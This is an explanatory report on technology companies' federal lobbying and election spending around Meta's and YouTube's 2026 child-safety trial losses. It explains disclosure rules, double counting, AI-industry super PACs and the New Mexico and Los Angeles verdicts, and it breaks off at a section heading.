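# Big Tech's Spending on Political Influence After Its 2026 Court Losses: The Issue One Report and What Followed

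## How US companies' political spending is reported and counted

On 21 April 2026, the US political reform group Issue One reported in *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* that eleven technology companies and trade associations had spent $20 million lobbying the federal government in the first three months of the year. It also reported that the industry had put more than $190 million into election committees. Issue One called the spending a "desperate campaign of damage control" by an industry that had just lost two child-safety trials, in Los Angeles and New Mexico.

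The lobbying and election figures come from separate disclosure systems, each with its own rules on what a company must declare and when. Readers need some knowledge of both systems, and of the group making the claim, to judge it.

### Issue One

Issue One is a Washington nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of large donors on government. It says it grew out of a 2014 merger between Fund for the Republic and Americans for Campaign Reform. It calls itself "crosspartisan" and hopes Congress will pass three federal bills, on corruption, presidential power and the information system, after a new president and Congress take office in January 2029.

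Issue One also campaigns for regulation of social media. In its *Impact Report* (2024), the group backs the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed federal law that would require online platforms to protect minors. It also wants to change Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. Issue One had therefore taken a side in the fight it described in April 2026. This doesn't cast doubt on its lobbying figures, which anyone can check against public filings, but "damage control" is best treated as the group's interpretation.

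Nearly all of Issue One's income comes from foundations and large donors. Its audited *Financial Statements* (2026) put their gifts at $6.6 million in the year to June 2025, down from $14.5 million the year before. Expenses were $9.5 million. Donors earmarked $441,375 of the 2025 money for "Tech Reform". The MacArthur Foundation's *Issue One* page lists grants of $5 million in 2024 and 2025. The Hewlett Foundation's *Issue One* page lists $1.2 million over three years from July 2023, and the Packard Foundation's *Issue One* page lists $885,000 since 2023. The group's 2024 list of donors who gave $100,000 or more also includes Project Liberty, Reset Tech Action and one anonymous donor.

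Critics dispute that Issue One is bipartisan. The group's profile on InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative watchdog, notes that the Democracy Alliance, a network of wealthy liberal donors, has recommended it. But former Republican members of Congress sit on Issue One's councils, and Charles Koch's network Stand Together appears among its mid-sized donors.

### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The $20 million comes from reports that companies and associations file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how the Act works in practice.

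Lobbying disclosure starts with registration. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, such as a phone call to a member of Congress, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time the person spends on that client over any three months. An organization that employs such a person must register within 45 days if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. An outside lobbying firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter.

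A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation or policy. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, the White House staff and the political leadership of the agencies, but not most career civil servants. Simple requests for a meeting and answers to a subpoena do not count as lobbying contacts. Companies must also report what they spend on research, planning and talking points prepared for use in a contact. When a chief executive flies to Washington to lobby an official, the company must include the fare and a share of the executive's salary, even if the executive lobbies too little to qualify as a lobbyist.

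Each registered organization then files a federal lobbying report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements* (2026) set 20 April as the deadline for the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One published its count the next day. Each report names the issues, the lobbyists and the bodies they contacted, but gives only one total for the quarter, with no breakdown by issue or date. Meta's filing therefore doesn't show how much it spent on child safety, AI or tax, or how much it spent before and after the March verdicts.

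The reported sum is a good-faith estimate. Filers tick a box if it is below $5,000 and otherwise round to the nearest $10,000, so a lobbying firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. The rounding hardly matters in a company total of several million dollars, but it can be large relative to a small total. Issue One also files reports, and LegiList's *Issue One* page, which collects official filings, lists exactly $10,000 for every quarter of 2025 and for the first quarter of 2026. The true amount for each quarter could be anywhere from $5,000 to about $15,000.

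The definition of lobbying a filer uses can affect its total far more than rounding does. Companies and trade associations may report under the tax code's definition instead of the Act's. If they do, they must include what they spent on lobbying state and local officials and on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact officials. Some "federal" totals therefore include spending on state lobbying. A filer must use one method for a whole calendar year but may switch in January, which could distort comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier. Issue One's own figures show how wide the gap between definitions may be. Its 2024 impact report put lobbying costs for the year to June 2024 at $961,651, an unaudited figure that includes its sister organization, Issue One Action. Its federal lobbying reports for the second half of that year add up to $50,000. The sister organization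 may account for part of the difference, and a broader definition of lobbying probably accounts for more.

Enforcement is light. The congressional officials who receive the reports can ask questions but must leave punishment to the US Attorney in Washington. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) that most lobbyists could document that they had met the reporting requirements, though 22 percent of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed their earlier federal jobs. From 2016 to 2025, Congress sent the Justice Department 12,391 referrals for failure to file. Incomplete job histories and unfiled reports have little effect on the spending totals of large companies that file every quarter.

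### Counting the same money twice

A company with its own lobbyists must include in its total everything it pays to outside lobbying firms, whether or not those firms file reports themselves. According to U.S. House of Representatives guidance, the company's total should therefore be larger than the amount any of those firms reports for it. The company must also ask its trade associations what share of its dues pays for lobbying and add that share.

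Outside lobbying firms also report their clients' payments as income. Suppose a company called Harbor spends $550,000 on its own lobbying staff and office in one quarter. It also pays Firm A $300,000 and Firm B $100,000, and $50,000 of its association dues fund lobbying.

| Report | What the amount covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Harbor's own | Staff, Firm A, Firm B and dues | $1,000,000 |
| Firm A's, for Harbor | Fees from Harbor | $300,000 |
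| Firm B's, for Harbor | Fees from Harbor | $100,000 |

Harbor spent $1 million. Someone who adds up every report that mentions Harbor will get $1.4 million, because the $400,000 in fees appears once as Harbor's expense and again as the firms' income. This mistake is easy to make because Harbor's report gives only the total, not a breakdown. The reports have also become easier to find together. *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches* (State and Federal Communications, 2026) describes a single public search site that replaced separate House and Senate sites at the end of July.

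Adding reports together is sometimes right, however. A company with no lobbyists on its payroll files nothing, so its outside firms' reports are the only record. A corporate group may also file through more than one subsidiary, so counting only one gives too low a total. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that Alphabet files this way. These choices can lead two careful people to different totals for the same company. Published totals for Meta's third quarter of 2026 conflict; *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives $5.9 million.

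Issue One's $20 million total may also count some money twice, because its eleven organizations include two trade associations, TechNet and NetChoice, along with nine companies. Any dues the companies paid toward the associations' lobbying would be counted twice. The overlap cannot be large, because the two associations together reported only $430,000, about 2 percent of the total.

### What lobbying reports leave out

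The first large gap in federal totals is state lobbying, apart from the amounts included through the tax-code method. Munis gives an example from Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic supported rival bills in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's preferred bill would have spared AI developers liability for certain disasters, including ones that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people. Anthropic's would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. Federal totals need not include what the two companies spent in the state capital.

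Most advertising spending also goes uncounted. If a company hires one firm to write a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives, the Act's own method counts the cost of the plan but not the media fees.

Grants to advocacy groups can far exceed a company's reported lobbying. Anthropic gave $20 million early in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic reported about $1.6 million in lobbying expenses for the first quarter. Under the disclosure guidance, a donor that gives money but takes no part in planning the recipient's lobbying has only a passive role, and the recipient need not list it as an affiliate.

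Companies report legal costs in their accounts. Meta (2026) reported costs and expenses of $51.6 billion for the third quarter, up 68 percent from a year earlier, including a legal charge of $9.89 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Records $9.89 Billion Legal Charge Tied to Teen Social Media Agreement* (2026) links the charge to an agreement over teenagers' use of social media. The charge is more than 1,600 times the $5.9 million lobbying figure for the same quarter. This comparison gives some idea of how little lobbying costs beside the liabilities that a change in the law might reduce, although paying to end a legal dispute is not political spending.

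Registered lobbyists and their employers report their campaign contributions in separate half-yearly reports, due at the end of January and July. Those reports also cover gifts to presidential inaugural committees and presidential libraries. The largest sums given for elections go through other channels.

### Super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups

Different laws govern lobbying, which tries to persuade officials already in office, and election spending, which helps decide who will hold office. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court allowed corporations to spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they act independently of the candidates. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which wants that framework overturned, describes the two main channels for this spending since the ruling.

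A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its reports to the Federal Election Commission name its large donors and list the dates and amounts of their gifts. An undisclosed-donor group, often called a dark-money group, is a nonprofit that can spend on politics without publicly naming its funders, including on "issue ads" that praise or attack a candidate by name. According to NOTUS (2026), if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group generally has to make public only an annual tax filing that states how much it raised. Donors may name themselves, so the public can know of a gift like Anthropic's even though the law did not require the recipient to disclose it.

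The two forms often work together. An undisclosed-donor group can give to a super PAC, which then names the group in its report but not the group's donors. Issue One's *New Data Illuminates How Secret Money Fuels 2026 Midterms* (2026) found that the four main super PACs working for the parties in congressional races raised $714.6 million between January 2025 and June 2026. More than a quarter of that, some $197.7 million, came from their own affiliated nonprofits.

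Super PAC reports can also leave it unclear whether an executive's donation should count as company spending. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors lighter regulation of AI, received $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. These were personal gifts reported under the Brockmans' names. Counting them as OpenAI's spending would require a judgment about influence that the filing alone cannot support.

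### Money raised, pledged and spent

Headlines often use whichever is largest of the amounts a committee has been pledged, has raised or has spent. A pledge is a promise to give, and it doesn't appear in election filings until the money arrives. Money raised is what the committee has received. Money spent is what it has paid out, which may be for advertisements, salaries or a transfer to another committee.

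The super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliates announced that they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, far more than the super PACs' filings show. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers August to December, lists receipts of $50.3 million, payments of $11.0 million and a balance of $39.3 million. Two affiliated super PACs had collected $750,000 more from other donors, according to NOTUS. That leaves about $74 million of the announced sum outside the filings. Some of it may have gone to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Some was probably promised but not yet paid. The super PAC took in another $25 million in the next quarter, but the network's announced total rose only to "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).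 The earlier total may have already included part of the new money, which would explain the small increase.

By 31 March 2026 the super PAC had received $75.5 million and paid out $24.4 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Most of the payments were transfers to affiliated groups, which bought the advertisements. As of June, the super PAC itself had still made no independent expenditures (spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without being coordinated with a campaign).

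Leading the Future's filings can lead to double counting in two ways. When it moved $10 million each to the super PACs Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026, the same $20 million appeared as spending in its report and as income in theirs. A less obvious case is in its 2025 filing, which lists a $25 million gift from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and then credits $12.5 million of that gift to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anyone adding up every line would get $75.1 million in contributions, but the committee received $50.1 million.

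Industry totals depend on which donors are counted. Issue One's "more than $190 million" covers money that technology companies and their leaders gave to super PACs. Five months later, the Campaign Legal Center counted over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors alone, including their gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. Both figures measure money given, not how much of it had been spent on advertising to voters.

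## Lobbying and election money before the verdicts, 2020 to early 2026

Technology companies had been raising their lobbying budgets for years before the verdicts of March 2026. A later increase is weak evidence that the court losses affected their spending, unless budgets grew faster than they had before.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, spent $19.68 million on federal lobbying in 2020 and more than $20 million in 2021, according to The Washington Times (2022). Issue One's Amelia Minkin found in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration* that Meta's spending rose 27 percent, from about $19 million in 2023 to $24.4 million in 2024. Spending by ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, grew faster. Axios (2025) reported that it rose from $2.8 million in 2022 to $8.7 million in 2023 and more than $10 million in 2024, while the company fought a bill that would force it to sell TikTok or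 face a US ban.

Child safety was already an issue before the verdicts. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3, but the bill died in the House at the end of the 2023–24 Congress. Issue One blamed the bill's failure on the companies' spending.

Munis reported that Big Tech's lobbying had nearly doubled since 2020. Meta's spending rose by only about a third between 2020 and 2025, so spending by other companies, some of which had barely lobbied before, must have grown much faster.

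### OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. It spent $260,000 on lobbying that year and $2.99 million in 2025. Its rival Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $3.1 million for the full year, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia, which designs many of the chips used for AI, returned to federal lobbying in December 2022. It spent $640,000 in 2024 and $4.95 million in 2025.

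Anthropic and Nvidia each spent more than $1 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, the first time either had spent that much in a quarter. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* lists semiconductor trade, energy and changes to export controls among Nvidia's subjects, and export controls, data centers and the GAIN AI Act among Anthropic's. That bill would make US chipmakers offer their chips to American buyers first. These subjects have little to do with teenagers on social media, so child-safety trials aren't needed to explain a rise in the AI companies' spending.

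Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Much of the firms' income from this work is also counted in their clients' lobbying totals.

### The 2025 totals

The eight companies Issue One counted for 2025 spent $36 million in the first half of the year, according to Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, and $71 million over the full year, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. The table compares each company's 2025 spending with Issue One's figure for 2024.

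| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.29 million |
| Alphabet | $14.8 million | $16.62 million |
| Microsoft | $10.4 million | $10.1 million |
| ByteDance | $10.4 million | $8.3 million |
| Nvidia | $0.64 million | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $2.99 million |
| Snap | $0.95 million | $1.02 million |
| X | $0.72 million | $0.72 million |
| Total | $64.1 million | $71.0 million |

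The total rose by about 11 percent, or $6.9 million. Most of the increase came from two AI companies, Nvidia ($4.3 million) and OpenAI ($1.2 million). The six established companies together spent only about 2 percent more than in 2024, after a rise of nearly 13 percent the year before.

Meta's $26.29 million was its highest annual total since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009. It was also more than any other company in any industry spent, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Lobbying cost Meta about 13 cents of every $1,000 of its $201 billion in 2025 revenue, so it could have afforded to double its lobbying at any time, whether or not it had lost in court.

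Meta's spending was also uneven within the year. Based on Munis' figures, it spent about $8.0 million in the first quarter of 2025. Based on Issue One's, it spent about $5.8 million in the second, $5.9 million in the third and $6.6 million in the fourth. In 2024, too, it spent more than half the year's total in the first six months. Comparing the first quarter of 2026 with the previous quarter could therefore make this pattern look like a reaction to events. Comparing it with the first quarter of 2025 avoids the problem.

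The total also depends on which companies are counted. Minkin's *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* reports that seven companies spent about $16 million in the third quarter of 2025, more than they had in any previous third quarter. That figure excludes Nvidia, whose $1.9 million would bring the total to nearly $18 million.

In April 2026 Issue One counted eleven organizations, its original eight companies plus Anthropic and the trade associations TechNet and NetChoice. Issue One (2026) later calculated that the eleven had spent $38 million in the first half of 2025, about $2 million more than the eight. Comparing a 2026 total for eleven organizations with the 2025 total for eight would mistakenly count that $2 million as growth.

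Amazon is in neither group, although it spent $17.89 million in 2025, second only to Meta. Bloomberg's count includes Amazon and comes to more than $100 million for the year. It puts Alphabet at $13.10 million, below Issue One's figure of $16.62 million, perhaps because Alphabet files through more than one subsidiary.

### The attempt to block state AI laws

In 2025, much of the industry's top priority in Washington was to stop states from regulating AI. Thirty-eight states adopted AI laws in the first nine months of the year, according to Quartz. Companies argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow them down and help China. They wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state law.

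The House of Representatives put a 10-year ban on state AI regulation into its version of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's version instead limited federal funding for states that regulated AI, though accounts differed on how much they could lose. Reuters reported that those states would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said the text put $42 billion in broadband funding at risk, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

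The ban was a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But they left most of the lobbying to trade associations. AppleInsider, citing a Financial Times report, said the association Incompas lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. All four declined to comment. American Edge, a group that does not disclose its donors and has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertisements for the ban, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Lobbying reports capture little of this spending, so the $71 million understates what the companies spent on the fight.

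On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI regulation that the industry had sought, as Morgan and Shepardson (2025) reported in *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ban. The day before the vote, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn had agreed with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's Republican chair, to cut it to five years and let states protect children online, provided their laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then withdrew from the compromise and offered the amendment that removed the ban. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Child safety had thus become an obstacle to the industry's main goal nine months before the verdicts.

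By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing both the White House and Congress to try again, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave federal officials several tasks:

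- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of the remaining federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
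- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws at odds with the order.

Issue One overstated the order's effect when it called it "a moratorium on AI regulation" that blocks state efforts to protect children online. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, and these laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress overrode them. Trump also told his advisers not to propose preempting lawful state child safety rules in the draft bill. But the order places no such limit on the task force, so a state law on children's use of chatbots could still face a federal lawsuit.

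The order gave the industry much of what it had sought, but a later president could withdraw it. Only Congress could make preemption last, so companies had a reason to keep lobbying in 2026 whatever happened in court.

### Leading the Future

About eight weeks after the Senate defeat, AI investors and executives launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its announcement, reprinted by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), listed Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity as backers. The group said it would support candidates of both parties who favored AI development and oppose those who wanted to constrain it. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio.

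Its leaders came from both parties. Zac Moffatt runs a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto once worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. They told the Wall Street Journal that they wanted to counter "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment".

Their model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) notes that Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, in 2024. It also spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. Andreessen Horowitz was among Fairshake's largest donors. Both the firm and OpenAI had supported the 10-year ban on state AI laws.

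In October 2025 Leading the Future added a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. The new group planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A $10 million campaign to persuade Congress to override state AI laws began on 24 November, according to a CNBC article that Newsio republished as *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

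At the end of 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliated committees still held $49.6 million, nearly all they had raised, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The election calendar would therefore have led to a surge in their spending in the spring of 2026 even if the technology companies had won both trials.

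### Meta's committees

Meta set up its own committees to influence state politics. The first, announced in August 2025, was Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, a name chosen so that its first four initials spell "Meta". A company spokesperson told Fox Business that the state's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation" (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*). California legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year.

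In September, Meta announced the American Technology Excellence Project, which would back state candidates across the country. Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to the two committees. It hired the Democratic firm Hilltop Public Solutions and the Republican strategist Brian Baker to run the national one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans, according to Quartz.

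According to CIO Dive, Meta gave the national committee three aims, which were defending US technology companies, advancing AI and "putting parents in charge". The last aim concerns children's safety online. Meta was preparing to spend on that issue in state elections about six months before the verdicts, though it emphasized AI much more in its statements.

### The committees that favor regulation

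Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, started a rival network called Public First in November 2025. They hoped to raise $50 million for candidates who support AI safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC for Democratic candidates, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, a super PAC for Republicans. The network also has a lead super PAC, Public First, and a nonprofit, Public First Action.

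Anthropic announced its $20 million gift to the nonprofit on 12 February 2026, the month before the verdicts. In its statement, Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts" to regulate AI. It listed the policies it hoped the group would advance:

- Developers of the most powerful AI models should have to disclose how they manage risks.
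- Congress should not override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards.
- The government should control exports of AI chips.
- New rules should target AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Critics say such rules would help Anthropic's business. Anthropic replies that they would bring it more scrutiny and should not apply to smaller developers.

It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money reached the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an online tracker of the network, describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and lists $5.5 million in gifts to the super PACs between 17 and 24 February. But Axios (2026) reported that Anthropic said its donations could not be used to influence the election of any particular candidate. The nonprofit also has other money. It held more than $50 million in April, at least $30 million of which must have come from undisclosed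 gifts.

All of these networks had announced their aims and first pledges before either verdict. This affects how to interpret the "more than $190 million" in Issue One's April report, because much of that money went to committees whose founders created them to fight over AI laws.

### Age checks and company-funded advocacy groups

Meta's clearest campaign on child safety before the verdicts was to have app stores check users' ages, which would place the duty on Apple and Google. Emily Birnbaum of Bloomberg described the campaign in a July 2025 article reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of the industry. Meta still held that position in September 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

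Meta's supporters compare an app store to a liquor store that checks its customers' identification. Apple answers that the app store is more like a mall and that Meta is the liquor store. Apple and Google also argue that age checks by app stores would threaten children's privacy and that individual apps are better placed to do the checking.

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check users' ages. Meta lobbied for the Utah and Louisiana laws and supported similar proposals in 20 states. But starting in 2024, at least eight states passed laws requiring social media platforms to check ages themselves.

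Three people familiar with the funding told Birnbaum that Meta was helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups leading the push for app-store checks. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* reports that the alliance also wrote the model for the App Store Accountability Act. Neither Meta nor the alliance answered directly when Birnbaum asked about funding, though Meta said the two had collaborated. Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland defended the policy, saying that parents "want a one-stop-shop to oversee their teen's online lives" and that 80 percent of American parents agreed app stores were best placed to provide it.

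The funding claim comes from unnamed sources and the article gives no amount, so the money can't be added to Meta's lobbying total. The claim is plausible, given Meta's open support for the same bills. Meta has been more open about another coalition, which it launched with Spotify and the dating company Match Group in April 2025 to challenge Apple and Google on age checks and other issues.

Other companies use outside groups too. The Apple-backed App Association ran advertisements in four states against app-store age checks. In California, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $50,000 on digital advertisements during a fight over a bill to make AI chatbots safer for children, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*. TechNet bought its own advertisements against the bill.

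The age-check dispute also split the industry's trade associations. Meta left one, Chamber of Progress, in 2024 but remained a member of another, NetChoice. NetChoice opposes all age-check laws and was suing in July 2025 to block several, including some that Meta preferred. Issue One's 2026 total therefore combines Meta's lobbying with that of an association working against part of Meta's agenda.

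## The New Mexico and Los Angeles verdicts of March 2026

The first of the two lawsuit losses in Issue One's headline came on 24 March 2026, when a jury in Santa Fe, New Mexico, found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and set a penalty of $375 million. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Both sums were small for companies of this size, but the legal argument behind the verdicts was a greater threat because lawyers in thousands of other cases could use it too.

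### New Mexico v. Meta

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in December 2023. The jury considered two claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act: that Meta had made false or misleading statements about the safety of its platforms, and that it had engaged in "unconscionable" practices, meaning that it took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. Torrez also accused Meta of creating a public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the community at large and that a court can order a company to remedy. Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided that claim himself, as he recounts in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), and ruled against Meta in August.

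The state built its case on an undercover investigation. Its agents posed as children on accounts they opened, then recorded the sexual solicitations they received and how Meta responded, according to the Associated Press (2026).

At trial, the state's lawyers contrasted Meta's public assurances with its internal research. Jurors weighed specific statements about safety by Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri, and Meta's global head of safety, Antigone Davis. Lee reported in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026) that jurors also used a checklist of problems the state said Meta had failed to disclose. These included trouble enforcing the ban on users under 13, the amount of content about teen suicide, and the role of Meta's algorithms in promoting sensational or harmful posts.

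Biedscheid's findings describe some of the internal documents:

- A 2018 report called features such as autoplay and endless scrolling "addictive-like".
- A June 2019 document said that 26 percent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers.
- In an October 2020 chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80 percent of improper connections between adults and minors.

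The findings draw on both phases of the trial, so the jury may not have seen every document. But witnesses discussed the 2018 report in February, during the jury phase. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, also told jurors that software so good at matching people with their interests would lead an adult interested in little girls to little girls.

Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses risks and works to remove harmful material, though some gets through. *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that Meta's lawyer Kevin Huff said in his closing argument that the state had to prove that Meta "intentionally lied", and that the company's safety work showed the opposite. A Meta spokesperson accused the state of "cherry picking select documents". Meta's executives acknowledged "problematic use" of its apps, but the company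 did not accept that social media addiction exists. After deliberating for one day, the jury found against Meta on both claims and concluded that it had acted willfully.

The law allowed a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation, so the total depended mostly on how jurors counted violations. Biedscheid told them to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it if Meta had. The jury settled on 37,500 and applied that number to both claims.

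| | Jury's award | State's request |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers counted | 37,500 | 208,700 |
| Violations, over two claims | 75,000 | 417,400 |
| Penalty for each violation | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $375 million | $2.09 billion |

News reports that mention 37,500 violations at $5,000 each, without the second claim, account for only half the penalty. Linda Payton, a juror, told the Associated Press that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers but thought each child was worth the maximum amount. Quartz reported that the state said its count of 208,700 monthly teenage users came from Meta. That count may overstate the number of individuals, since some teenagers may have had more than one account. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) describes 37,500 as a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies a total of only about 150,000.

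The judge's counting instruction required jurors to decide how many teenagers would have stayed away from Instagram if Meta had been open about the risks. They did not have to decide that Instagram had made any child ill, so the New Mexico penalty depends less than the Los Angeles award on the scientific dispute about social media and mental health.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The Los Angeles plaintiff, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, went by her initials, K.G.M., in court papers, and her lawyers called her Kaley. She said she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, according to *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives her age when she started using Instagram as 11. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13.

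Kaley testified that she was on social media "all day long" as a child. At school she would run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She used beauty filters, constantly compared herself with others, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a disorder in which people fixate on supposed flaws in their appearance.

Her lawyers, led by Mark Lanier, blamed features that make an app hard to put down, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and constant notifications. According to a Meta document they showed the jury, to win with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens." According to another memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps. Zuckerberg replied that keeping young users safe had always been a priority and that people would not keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

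Jurors then answered seven yes-or-no questions about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). They found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and had failed to warn users of a danger they would not recognize themselves. They also found that the negligence and the failure to warn were each a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The jury answered yes to the same seven questions about YouTube on a separate *Verdict Form* (2026).

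Some news outlets went further than these answers. Several said the jury had found that the companies knew their designs were dangerous, but jurors had decided only whether the companies knew or "should" reasonably have known. Michigan Public said the jury had found that the apps should be treated as defective products, but the questions concerned negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. On a third *Verdict Form*, jurors made the harsher finding that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They found this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil claims require.

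That finding allowed the jury to award punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

The Los Angeles case was closer than the New Mexico one. Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours, and two of the twelve consistently sided with the companies, but California required only nine votes on each question.

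### Suing over design instead of posts

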